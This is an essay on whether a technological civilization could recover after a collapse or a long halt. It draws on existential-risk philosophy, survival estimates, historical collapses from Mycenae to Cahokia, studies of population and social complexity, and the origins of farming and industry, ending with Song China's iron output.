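# Could a technological civilization recover after a long halt or a collapse?

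## What would count as recovery, and why would failing to recover matter?

Civilizational recovery is the return of a society, after a collapse, to roughly its previous technological level, with the ability to advance further. A collapse is an event after which people can no longer make most industrial and later technology, such as bulk steel, artificial fertilizer, antibiotics and computer chips. Industrial civilization as a whole has never collapsed, though regional societies have many times, so the evidence on whether it would recover has to come from older and smaller cases, geology and economics. Few people have tried to answer the question. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, suggest that it falls between too many fields for any university department to take it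 up.

Technology can also stop without collapsing, or slip back only part of the way. Four cases, from mild to severe:

1. A halt at today's level. Technology stops advancing, but nothing disappears. Picture the year 2300 with the power stations, vaccines and aircraft of the 2020s, all in working order and none of them any better.
2. Partial regression. A society loses some technologies and keeps the rest. When the Soviet Union fell, Cuba expected to lose the use of its trucks and spent years breeding oxen to plough its fields. Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher whom Wiblin and Harris interviewed, also cites Polynesian islanders who lost the skill of building boats and could no longer leave.
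3. A fall to pre-industrial farming. The geochemist Harrison Brown (1954), in *The Challenge of Man's Future*, expected such a world to resemble most of the China of the 1950s, or Europe in the early eighteenth century. Wood and falling water would supply the only energy. There would be almost no metal, no vaccines and no large industry, and death rates would be high.
4. A fall to hunting and gathering. Survivors lose farming as well as industry, and live as all humans did until about 12,000 years ago. A draft on technological stagnation that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 takes this as its pessimistic case.

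Whether a society "can recover" depends on where it starts and what it is trying to reach. Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) divides full recovery into three stages: from foraging to settled farming, from farming to an organized state like medieval England, and from there to industry. A society might complete one stage easily and get stuck at the next.

Even people who study recovery disagree about what it means. One reader of Rodriguez's draft wondered whether its estimates referred to passing the present level of technology, reaching a stable society that was advancing again, or regaining today's income per head. Another guessed that the endpoint was around 1945, because the draft counted only natural threats during the recovery and nuclear weapons add a new kind of threat from then on. Recovery could also mean being able to use a technology or being able to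 make it. Survivors might run salvaged computers within a few years but need centuries to manufacture one. Measured by population alone, recovery looks quick. At the 1960s growth rate of about 2.2% a year, a population that had lost nine tenths of its members would return to its old size in roughly a century, even if it had not rebuilt any industry.

What counts as recovery also depends on how much time is allowed. A recovery that takes a thousand years would not count as one for the people who live through the collapse, but for humanity as a whole the only hard deadline is extinction. An asteroid or a supervolcano could wipe out a species that lacks the technology to protect itself. If the combined hazard rate of such disasters, meaning the chance per year that one happens, is *h* and recovery takes *T* years, the chance of surviving long enough to recover is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A slow recovery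 is therefore dangerous only when *T* is a sizable fraction of 1/*h*, unless something else makes recovery impossible no matter how much time is available.

### Permanent loss as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of its potential. One class of such outcomes is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point where its productive power and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into unrecovered collapse, plateauing, and a cycle of repeated collapses. Only plateauing, a halt that never ends, is stagnation in the ordinary sense, and the term is clearer when used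 only for that.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord classifies the same outcomes by what becomes permanent. He lists a world without humans, "a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse)", and a dystopia from which there is no escape. All three are existential catastrophes by his definition because they destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord's "unrecoverable" is stronger than Bostrom's "unrecovered". If an asteroid killed survivors who were rebuilding industry, their collapse would be unrecovered even though recovery had been possible. A comfortable halt at today's level doesn't fit neatly into Ord's list, since civilization would be intact and life in it need not be terrible.

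The argument for ranking a world of surviving farmers close to extinction goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between those two is far larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction also removes every future generation. His comparison assumes that the surviving 1% rebuild. If *V* is the value of a long future in which civilization recovers, and *v* is the value of a future in which people never rebuild and farm until a natural disaster ends the species, then extinction loses *V* and an unrecovered collapse loses *V* − *v*, which is nearly as much if *v* is small. A collapse with a probability *r* of recovery therefore has an expected long-run loss of (1 − *r*)(*V* − *v*), in addition to the deaths.

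Bostrom's modest projection for Earth is a billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10^18 years of human life. Brown thought that a worldwide farming society could support about 5 billion people. If it lasted a million years, it would contain roughly 5 × 10^15 years of life, half of one percent as much, entirely because it would end sooner. If it also lasted a billion years, it would contain more life than Bostrom's projection, and the argument that failing to recover matters would have to rest on how much better life is with advanced technology.

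Many people reject the ranking. On many moral views, failing to bring someone into existence doesn't wrong or deprive them, so an empty future is not a further loss on top of the deaths. *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that extinction and collapse are bad on many more moral theories than plateauing is, and recommends discussing them separately. That seems right, but much of the agreement about collapse concerns the billions of deaths, and would hold even if recovery were certain. The ideal of technological maturity is also open to dispute. In a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace its first phase to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, which values using technology to take people beyond present human limits. A reader who doesn't share that ideal has less reason to think it a catastrophe if a decent world stays as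 it is.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a further objection in *High Risk, Low Reward*. He accepts the concern for future people but disputes the size of *V*. In his model, as described in a forum summary of the paper, each century is worth *w* and carries a constant risk *q* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *w*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and eliminating this century's risk adds only one more. A rebuilt industrial world that faced such risks would have a short expected future, and a long-lived farming world might be worth more. Anyone defending the original ranking has to believe that the dangerous period will end and that risk will then stay very low for a very long time.

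### Would enough people survive to begin again?

The difference between extinction and an unrecovered collapse matters only if a collapse leaves survivors. Rodriguez examined whether one would in a 2020 analysis for the Forethought Foundation, a research group. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water, power, transport and government, producing little or nothing at the same time for more than six months. A world whose power stations stood idle for seven months and then restarted would qualify, although it had lost no technology. She judged how likely each of three death tolls was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

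| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, in Rodriguez's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, severe but temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Part of Rodriguez's case is that survivors would have what she calls, after the science writer Lewis Dartnell, a grace period, in which they live off existing stocks while they learn to feed themselves. The fewer the survivors, the longer it would last. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she estimated that the food in shops and grain stores, shared equally, would last a week or two if half of humanity died, and years if 99% did.

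Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to continue is between 100 and 1,000 people, so extinction requires almost every group of survivors to fail. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but a 99% failure rate among groups that large is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A long global winter or a persistent disease would strike many of them together, and Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the risk to the extent that this happens.

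Survivors of a collapse might not know how to feed themselves. The Burke and Wills expedition starved in parts of Australia where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food there. But Rodriguez notes that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, before accounting for damage to climate or infrastructure.

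These are one researcher's judgments. Rodriguez says she spent five to ten hours on her section about surviving without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and expert interviews, and she describes the whole analysis as a first step. Dartnell, who helped supervise it, is more pessimistic than she is about whether civilization would keep running after losing half its people. Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. Even if her turning point were too low by a factor of ten, extinction would be the likelier result only if a catastrophe killed about 99.99% of humanity or more.

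### The one-chance argument

Survivors who can feed themselves may still never rebuild industry. Brown made an early, careful argument for this. Earlier generations, he wrote, found copper crystals and pieces of coal lying on the ground, iron that was easy to mine, and oil that shallow drilling could reach. By 1954, miners were following seams ever deeper, and oil companies were drilling thousands of feet down, often under the sea. This work requires complex machines that only an industrial society can build. The first industrial society needed the rich deposits to develop, and used them up in the process. Brown concluded that if a catastrophe stopped machine civilization, it "will probably never again come into existence".

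He thought recovery was still possible, but that the world was "quickly approaching the point" at which it would not be. He meant the warning to prompt action on war, population growth and new sources of energy. He also expected the least industrialized peoples to survive a collapse best and to inherit the Earth.

The astronomer Fred Hoyle had also worried about these deposits, though more about metals than fuels. In *The Place of Technology in Civilization*, a talk given in Los Angeles, Hoyle (1953) said that coal and oil might last some 500 years and that sunlight could replace them, but that the known deposits of many metals would last only about fifty years at the rate they were then being mined. He was discussing the slow decline of a civilization still in operation, which could look for better ways to smelt poor ores. A decade later he considered a society starting again from nothing,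 which would not have that option.

The usually quoted version of the argument comes from Hoyle's *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964). Hoyle argued that with coal, oil and high-grade ores gone, no species, "however competent", could climb from primitive conditions to high technology, so each planet gets "one chance, and one chance only". He left out Brown's "probably", but he too hedged on timing, writing that humanity had exhausted these resources "or soon will have". The passage contains no figures. Joel N. Franklin, a Caltech professor who reviewed the book, admired Hoyle's courage in being subjective and speculative, and that description fits this passage.

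Hoyle was also answering a different question from Brown's. He was rebutting the idea that another species would evolve to take humans' place if they failed. The missing coal would hinder human survivors just as much, so his argument applies to them too, but they would have advantages that a species evolving millions of years later would lack. Brown's farmers have practically no metal, yet an industrial society leaves behind enormous quantities of refined metal in its buildings and machines. As Jehn remarks, survivors would only have to melt it down. They would also have books and know that engines and electricity are possible.

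## How have societies recovered from collapse in the past?

Because pre-industrial societies had no industrial technology to lose, historians and archaeologists define their collapse in social and political terms. Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, uses the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. In practice that means fewer officials, specialists, monuments and long trade routes, and usually fewer people. The end of a state doesn't count as collapse on its own. Luke Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and notes that most states ended without their societies collapsing.

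Population, government, writing and technology can all return after a collapse, but rarely at the same time, so each case below has more than one recovery time.

### From Mycenae to Hiroshima

In about 1200 BCE, a network of trading states covered the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East. It included Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, and the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece. Within a century, the Hittite and Mycenaean states had disappeared, and Egypt and Assyria were much weaker. Kemp's Aeon essay *The rewards of ruin* cites population losses of 40 to 60% across Greece and up to 75% in Babylonia, though he thinks such figures are probably exaggerated.

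The Greeks also lost writing. Mycenaean clerks had kept the palace accounts in a script now known as Linear B, and when the palaces fell nobody needed the clerks. Greeks didn't write again for about four centuries. Then they adopted a simpler script instead of reviving Linear B. They adapted it from the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people on the coast of present-day Lebanon who had never stopped writing.

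The western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century CE. The city of Rome shrank from around 1 million people to 30,000, and according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, it didn't pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. The city took about 1,400 years to recover, but its population is a poor measure of the wider recovery. Ancient Rome was huge partly because the state gave its citizens free grain, and many people left when the grain stopped. Long before the 1930s, Europeans had printing presses, mechanical clocks and railways, which the Romans never had.

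Whole regions are a better guide to recovery. The historian Bret Devereaux, in his blog series *Collections* (ACOUP, 2022), reproduces Bruce Frier's estimates of when each part of the Roman Empire regained its population of 164 CE.

| Region | Population in 164 CE (millions) | Year regained |
|---|---|---|
| Danube region | 4.0 | 1100 |
| Gaul and Germany | 9.0 | 1200 |
| Iberian Peninsula | 7.5 | 1200 |
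| Italy | 7.6 | 1250 |
| Greece | 3.0 | 1650 |
| Egypt | 5.0 | 1850 |
| Anatolia | 9.2 | 1875 |

The eastern dates are late for reasons other than a slower recovery from the fifth century. The east's decline came later and more slowly, it was more densely settled to begin with, and the great cities of the medieval Islamic world, such as Baghdad, mostly grew up beyond the old Roman frontier.

In the Roman west, archaeologists surveying the countryside found that the number of occupied rural sites often fell by half or more, and by three quarters in one area near Rome, so people had not simply moved there from the cities. Some of that drop is an illusion, because sixth-century villagers built in wood and used little pottery, which makes their homes harder to find. But Devereaux thinks the decline is too large and too consistent for this to explain all of it. In his account, output per person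 fell, people ate worse, and the same land came to support fewer of them. The population then stayed low, with very little growth from about 600 to 900. Western Europe had settled at a stable lower level rather than recovering slowly, and it began to rise again only when conditions changed.

The Black Death of the 1340s killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and about a tenth of humanity. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, yet A Happier World reports little harm to the continent's technological and economic development. Farmers abandoned the poorest land and kept the best, so each survivor produced more, and wages rose. The plague left the economy's methods and institutions largely in place, whereas the fall of Rome damaged them. The number of deaths therefore doesn't reliably predict how much technology a society will lose.

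Hiroshima recovered faster than any of these. The atomic bomb of August 1945 killed around 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged 90% of the city's buildings. Within days a nearby bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps were working. The population passed its pre-war level within a decade, and the city now has 1.2 million people. But Hiroshima was one city in a country that still had railways, engineers and a government.

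Some places never recovered. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near present-day St. Louis, grew to between 10,000 and 15,000 people in the second half of the eleventh century. According to Kemp, half of them left within about fifty years once trouble began. A little over a century later the site was empty, along with a region stretching hundreds of kilometers to the southeast. Nobody rebuilt the city, and the Native Americans of the area have no stories about it. Much of the wider culture survived, however, in other communities that went on farming. The region also had only about two centuries to recover before Europeans and their diseases arrived, while Gaul needed about seven centuries after the western Roman empire fell. Cahokia didn't recover in the time it had, but that doesn't mean recovery was impossible.

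### 154 downturns in 16 regions

Famous collapses are a biased sample, since people remember large empires and dramatic endings. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked for a broader pattern across 30,000 years in 16 regions, including the Yukon, Korea, Peru and South Africa. They used radiocarbon dates, more than 40,000 of them according to The New York Times (2024). Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, shells and bones, so a curve made by adding up the probable ages of all the dated material from a region should rise and fall with its population.

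For each region the team fitted a model of steady exponential growth and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. A downturn was any period in which the real curve fell below the band that held 90% of the simulations. They found 154 of them. For each one they took the level at the start (*b*), at the lowest point (*x*) and at the end (*e*), and calculated two scores:

- Resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)
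- Resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

Suppose the curve starts at 100, falls to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end of the downturn. Its resistance is 0.43 and its resilience is 0.6. Resistance would be 0 if the curve fell to 0, and resilience would be 1 if it returned to 100.

The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 of the 154 lasted more than 500. About a third involved a fall of more than half. In 86% of cases, the curve was still lower at the end of the downturn than at the start. Median resilience was 0.64, which for a population in that position means regaining about 78% of what it had lost. Another downturn often interrupted the return to the starting level. The 98 years is therefore how long a population stayed unusually small, not how long it took to recover fully.

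Populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and regained more afterwards. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood downturns (resistance) and 29% of the variation in how well they recovered (resilience). Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, and Riris and colleagues suggest that this repeated exposure made them better at coping, perhaps because survivors passed on what they had learned. If they are right, the modern world would be less prepared for a global collapse because it has never been through one.

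This result needs caution because the team calculated frequency by dividing the number of downturns a region had been through so far by the length of the downturn in question. A shorter downturn therefore gets a higher frequency, and it also has less time to become deep, so some of the link between frequency and resistance may come from the calculation itself. The resilience score is odd too, because it falls again when a population ends well above its starting level. Many of the lowest scores, in Korea, central China and the Caribbean, belong to populations that had grown past their old size.

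Radiocarbon dates are also an indirect measure of population. The curve depends on what archaeologists chose to dig up and date, and a dip can mean that people died or that they moved away. Specialists disagree about how far to trust such curves, and *Layers of assumptions* (Torfing, 2015) is part of a dispute with three other archaeologists about using them to infer the population of Neolithic Europe. Even a perfect curve would only track population, so it would not show losses of knowledge, such as Greece losing writing or builders in the west forgetting how to make Roman concrete. Riris was reluctant to draw lessons for the present when The New York Times asked, and John Haldon, a Princeton historian who wasn't involved, thought that a pattern over such a long period would not help with current decisions.

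### A typical rise of 2,500 years

Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, measured social complexity instead of population. They used Seshat, a databank of features of past societies in 35 areas of the world, recorded century by century for up to 10,000 years. Nine characteristics, covering a society's size, layers of administration, writing, money and the like, combine into a single score, which Wand and Hoyer rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

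Complex societies arose at very different dates, so the two researchers shifted each area's history until the growth periods lined up. Year zero became the first century in which an area's score passed a fixed threshold. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to all the areas together:

*f*(*t*) = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(−*c*(*t* − *d*)))

Here *b* is the low plateau where societies start, *a* + *b* is the high plateau they approach, *c* sets how steep the rise is, and *d* marks its midpoint. To see how uncertain the plateaus were, the researchers refitted the curve to 1,000 random resamplings of the areas. On average, the curve took about 2,500 years to rise from the low plateau to the high one.

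The estimate of 2,500 years depends on where a plateau begins. With thresholds closer to the two plateaus, the rise takes about 4,000 years. A direct count of how long each area took, without the fitted curve, gives an average of 2,200 years. Wand and Hoyer consider their estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude.

In every area, complexity fell sharply at some point during its rise, then recovered and kept increasing. No area kept one continuous set of institutions throughout the rise, and the longest period of continuity lasted about 1,700 years. Losing one or more states seems to have been a normal part of becoming a complex society.

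The sample is biased toward that conclusion. Wand and Hoyer had to leave out 12 of the 35 areas, including all of those in Australia and Oceania, because their scores never reached the threshold. An area that fell back early and stayed there would be among those 12. Wand and Hoyer suspect that these areas mostly needed more time, since their records averaged about six centuries, against nearly six thousand years for the other 23. They may be right, but we can't estimate how often areas fail from a dataset that keeps only the ones that eventually succeeded.

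The 2,500 years is also how long development took the first time, among people who had either never seen a state or had to import one. Survivors of a modern collapse would know about writing, money and government, and could be much quicker. The curve tops out at the pre-industrial level because most of the data stop before 1850. Jehn based his estimate of the total recovery time partly on these two studies, neither of which covers industrialization.

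### Were ordinary people better off?

A society can become smaller and simpler while life improves for the people still in it. Kemp argues that this happened often, and that the usual picture of dark ages comes from the small elite who could write and who had the most to lose. His main evidence is skeletons, because taller people have usually eaten better and been ill less often. Mycenaean kings averaged 172.5 cm and their peasants 166.1 cm. After the Bronze Age kingdoms fell, men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller. Under Roman rule, Italians ended up about 8 cm shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. After the western empire fell, heights rose across continental Europe, and people had fewer cavities and bone lesions.

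Kemp gives several reasons why people could be better off after a collapse. Farmers no longer had to give up grain as tax, so they kept more of it and could raise more animals. Fewer people lived in crowded, disease-ridden cities. Where the population had fallen, workers could demand better pay. He also doubts that collapses killed as many people as the usual figures imply, because most people flee from danger if they can. The Syrian civil war, for example, killed about 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million. His modern example of a beneficial collapse is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Infant mortality, extreme poverty and nearly every other measure of well-being then improved more than in neighboring countries that had kept their governments.

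Rome is the most disputed case. Devereaux argues that its fall was a disaster for ordinary people. Lead from metalworking found in polar ice, dated shipwrecks and animal bones at settlements all point to less coinage, less trade and less meat. He originally cited people's heights as evidence too, but added a correction after publication because a larger study by Willem Jongman and two colleagues found that people grew shorter as the Roman population increased and taller as it fell. The researchers attributed this to the diseases that came with crowding and trade, and found that diets improved as people got shorter. Devereaux is still unsure about the skeletal evidence because wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, so the remaining bones may come disproportionately from the poor.

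*The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a post on the blog Book and Sword, argues that human health suffered badly under Rome even as people acquired more goods than ever before. After the fall, a farmer in Gaul may have been healthier than his great-grandfather but had a worse roof, worse pots and nobody to trade with. For recovery, the pots matter more than the farmer's health, because they are a sign of how much specialized production a society can sustain. Kemp's argument matters too, because people who are glad to be rid of the old order have less reason to rebuild it. That may be part of why Cahokia stayed empty.

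Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* mentions the complaint that Kemp overstates both the harms of governments and the benefits of collapse. But Kemp does not claim those benefits for a collapse today. In *The rewards of ruin* he proposes a "Somalia-Denmark rule": the more a state helps its citizens and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be for them. Many modern states do far more for people than Rome or Mycenae did. The powers fighting over what was left would also have nuclear weapons, of which Kemp counts around 10,000.

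Kemp treats the modern world as an intensification of the past, but the magazine's reviewer objects that past collapses may be little guide to a modern one if it would be so different. The reviewer finds the part of the book about the future its weakest. The rule does fit the Somali case, but Somalia lost its government while other countries went on making medicines, vehicles and telephones. A global collapse would remove those suppliers as well.

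### From regional collapses to a global one

Every recorded recovery happened while most of the world's people carried on as before. A Happier World notes that no known catastrophe has killed more than 20% of humanity, and Roman points out that catastrophes have rarely reached far enough to cause widespread collapse. The Greeks could borrow an alphabet, western Europe could trade with and learn from Constantinople, where the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years, and Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan. Wand and Hoyer found that most areas grew complex with the help of outsiders, through conquest or less direct influence. The many regional recoveries are therefore weaker evidence about recovery from a global collapse than their number suggests, because the recovering societies depended on others that had survived.

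People in Upper Egypt and the Yellow River valley built some of the first large states with no older states nearby to copy. Over the next three thousand years, Egypt broke apart several times and reunited while keeping much of the same culture. Neighboring states clearly speed recovery, but these cases suggest that farming societies probably don't need them to rebuild a state. The cases don't show whether a society could regain industry, because none has yet had to do so after losing it completely.

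Most people in past societies also knew how to feed themselves. Around 90% of Romans lived in the countryside even at the empire's height, and when the government disappeared they could go on farming, if less productively. In the richest countries today only a few percent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, fertilizer and spare parts from factories that a collapse would close. Rodriguez counts one to two billion subsistence farmers, whose position is closer to that of the Romans. They live mostly in poorer countries, while a large share of the engineers, machine builders and chip makers live in rich ones, so the people best able to survive a global collapse might be on different continents from those best able to rebuild industry.

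## Would farming and industry arise a second time?

Survivors who had lost industry would have to develop it again, and if they had lost farming too, they would have to redevelop that first. People took up farming independently in many parts of the world after the last ice age, but industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there.

### Farming began many times

Farming began independently too many times to have been a fluke, even by the lowest of three counts. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals without learning how from others. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, counts at least seven, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns* gives up to 19. The counts may differ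 partly because archaeologists can't always tell an independent start from one that neighbors inspired.

Most of these beginnings of farming fall between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago or between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. Rodriguez infers from the early ones that farming follows quickly once the climate allows it, and expects survivors who had lost it to farm again within years. But the first farming developed quickly only by the standards of prehistory. Wild wheat drops its ripe seeds on the ground, and early farmers needed varieties that kept them on the stalk. According to Larson and colleagues, this change took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice, and was probably unintended, since people who cut the stalks brought home the seeds that had stayed on.

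Survivors could farm again within years only if they still had domesticated crops. They probably would, since so many people grow their own food. But the trait that makes cereals easy to harvest also makes them bad at spreading their own seed. If everyone stopped planting for a few generations, the crops would mostly disappear from the fields, and people would have to find a seed vault or start again with wild grasses.

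Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, is much less confident about a start from nothing. Modern humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before anyone farmed, which suggests to him that the chance is low, unless the climate had held them back.

### The climate condition

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that it was. The ice-age climate was dry and unstable, and the air contained little of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Greenland ice cores record spikes of warmth and cold that lasted only a decade or two, and the sea temperature off California swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the past 11,600 years. People need many generations to develop crops and the habits of living on them, and the ice-age climate changed too quickly for them to finish.

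In this account, once the climate settled, farming became compulsory in the long run because farmers multiplied and put pressure on neighbors who did not farm. This could take a very long time. In Australia and much of western North America, people were still hunting and gathering in recent centuries on land that looks highly suitable for crops.

Matranga objects that people had lived nearer the equator for tens of thousands of years without farming, in conditions much like those in which farming later began. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* instead attributes farming to more extreme seasons. Suppose a wandering band finds 1.6 units of food in July and 0.6 in December. If it settled in one place and stored food, it would have 1 unit in each month. It would eat less in total, 2 units instead of 2.2, but no longer go hungry every winter. In Matranga's model, the benefit of food is measured by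 its logarithm, so the band prefers to settle. People who live beside a granary then have good reason to try planting. In the climate data, an 8°C larger temperature difference between summer and winter is associated with adopting farming about 1,000 years earlier.

Slow changes in the Earth's orbit caused the sharper seasons. If Matranga is right, hunter-gatherers after a collapse might not have the same incentive to start farming, even in a stable climate. Survivors who still had wheat and knew what it was for wouldn't need that incentive to farm.

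Climate is also the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. When she published her draft, more than two years after writing it, she added a note saying she now thought technological stagnation was somewhat more likely. She wrote that human-caused warming might become extreme enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to their current level for hundreds of thousands of years. The note doesn't include a temperature or a probability.

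The ocean absorbs most of the excess carbon dioxide over hundreds to thousands of years, and chemical reactions with rock remove the rest far more slowly, so the warming would last a long time but begin to ease well before it ended. A collapse would also stop most emissions, so warming would be most dangerous if the collapse came late, after people had burned much more fossil fuel.

Extreme warming might not prevent farming. Farming and herding began in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, according to *Unravelling domestication*. A 2001 UC Davis press release, *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing*, reports that Richerson and colleagues thought global cooling was a bigger problem for human survival than warming. But no farming society has lived in a world five or six degrees hotter than today's. Higher temperatures reduce the yields of the main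 cereals, especially in the tropics, where many crops already grow near their heat limit. Warming lengthens the growing season in cold countries such as Canada, though much of the soil there is poor.

Extreme warming therefore seems more likely to shrink farming and move it toward the poles than to end it everywhere. That would still hinder recovery, because many of today's subsistence farmers, the people best prepared to survive a collapse, live in the tropics. They might have to migrate or change crops just when trade and transport had failed. If Richerson and colleagues are right about the ice age, a climate that kept changing abruptly would be worse for farmers than a hot but steady one.

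### One industrial revolution

In a talk titled *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2019) concluded that we have reason to expect survivors to regain farming, but not much reason to expect them to regain industry, because farming had many origins and industry only one. China and Bengal had most of the things that historians usually list as requirements for industry, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but neither industrialized on its own. To Jebari, this makes Britain's success look like luck.

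In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a forum post about the talk, MichaelA (2020) suggests in reply that farming spread slowly enough for distant peoples to invent it independently before it reached them. Industry reached other societies within decades, so any that might have industrialized a few centuries later never had the chance to do so independently. MichaelA calls this very speculative, but some arithmetic supports it.

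Suppose that 11 regions could industrialize, and that each would need 2,000 years on average to do it alone. If industry took 100 years to spread from the first region to the other ten, the chance that none of the ten would start independently in that time is e^(−10 × 100/2,000), or about 61%. If each region needed 10,000 years on average, the chance is about 90%. A single origin is only about one and a half times as likely with the 10,000-year average as with the 2,000-year one, so it is weak evidence for the longer time. If industry had instead taken 3,000 years to spread, as farming roughly did, about eight of the ten regions would have industrialized independently with the 2,000-year average.

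The long wait before the first industrial revolution is better evidence that industry is hard to develop. If 11 regions each needed 2,000 years on average, we would expect the first to succeed in under 200. Yet large states with writing, mines and skilled metalworkers existed for thousands of years before Britain had factories. Perhaps very few of them could have industrialized, or perhaps people had to accumulate many smaller inventions first.

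One commenter on MichaelA's post points out that humans took hundreds of thousands of years to begin farming but only about 10,000 more to industrialize. MichaelA replies that the number of people may matter more than the number of years, and far more people were alive at any one time after farming began. We have only one case to go on, so neither argument settles the question. Rodriguez accounts for this uncertainty by modeling how long industry might take to appear if history ran again, and even the optimistic version of the model gives an average of thousands of years.

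Another commenter, David Manheim, thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. Survivors would have that awareness unless a collapse destroyed almost all knowledge. If he is right, a second industrial revolution could be likely even if the first was very unlikely.

### Song China and Rome

Some economic historians think other societies came close to industrializing long before Britain, most often citing China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and the early Roman Empire. People draw opposite lessons from these cases. If these economies would have kept growing without an invasion or a plague, industry can't be very rare, but if they stalled despite seeming to have everything they needed, industrializing must also require some rarer condition that they lacked.

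Song China had movable type, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons of freight. Officials registered 6.2 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101. In the most famous estimate, *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (Hartwell, 1962) put China's output of taxed iron in 1078 at about 75,000 tons.

Hartwell estimated iron output from tax records. The state took in roughly 3,560 tons from state-regulated ironworks and 3,680 tons from private ones. He believed that both figures were a tax of one tenth, so he multiplied them by ten and added 2,166 tons for works whose receipts were missing, for a total of about 75,000 tons. As a check, he noted that one prefecture had paid 206 tons in 1078, and that officials expected 2,340 tons from its mines and smelters six years later. Earlier writers had treated the recorded amounts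 as the whole output, which would be little more than 7,000 tons. Hartwell thought that untaxed ironworks might have produced as much again as the taxed ones, which would bring the total to about 150,000 tons. Historians still dispute his estimate.

Even 75,000 tons was less than a kilogram per person in a country of perhaps 80 million. England in 1620 made about 18,500 tons of bar iron for some 5 million people, nearly four kilograms each, and was still more than a century away from the Industrial Revolution. A country could evidently also lead the world in iron for two millennia without industrializing. Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, writes that around 1600 the Chinese iron industry was the largest and most efficient in the world and had been for 2,000 years. He dates the blast furnace, which Rodriguez lists as a Song invention, to the third century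 BCE or earlier.

Song China was rich, but incomes in the country as a whole were not rising. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate that average income in the district around the capital, Kaifeng, was more than twice that in Britain. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, describe China's output per head in this period as fluctuating at a high level.

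To find out why, Broadberry and Zhai split growth in output per head into two parts. The first is growth in land, capital and education per head, each weighted by its share of costs. The second is the remaining growth, which they treat as a measure of innovation in a broad sense, including better organization as well as better machines. Under the Northern Song the innovation part was positive, but the population grew so fast that each person had less to work with, which canceled the gain from innovation.

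The Jurchen, a people from the northeast, conquered northern China in 1126, and Rodriguez dates the final stall to the fall of the Song dynasty in the thirteenth century. Invasion may well have ended the iron boom, but it can't explain why incomes had not risen before it. Song China looks like a rich and inventive farming society that had not escaped the usual trap, in which population growth absorbs the extra output.

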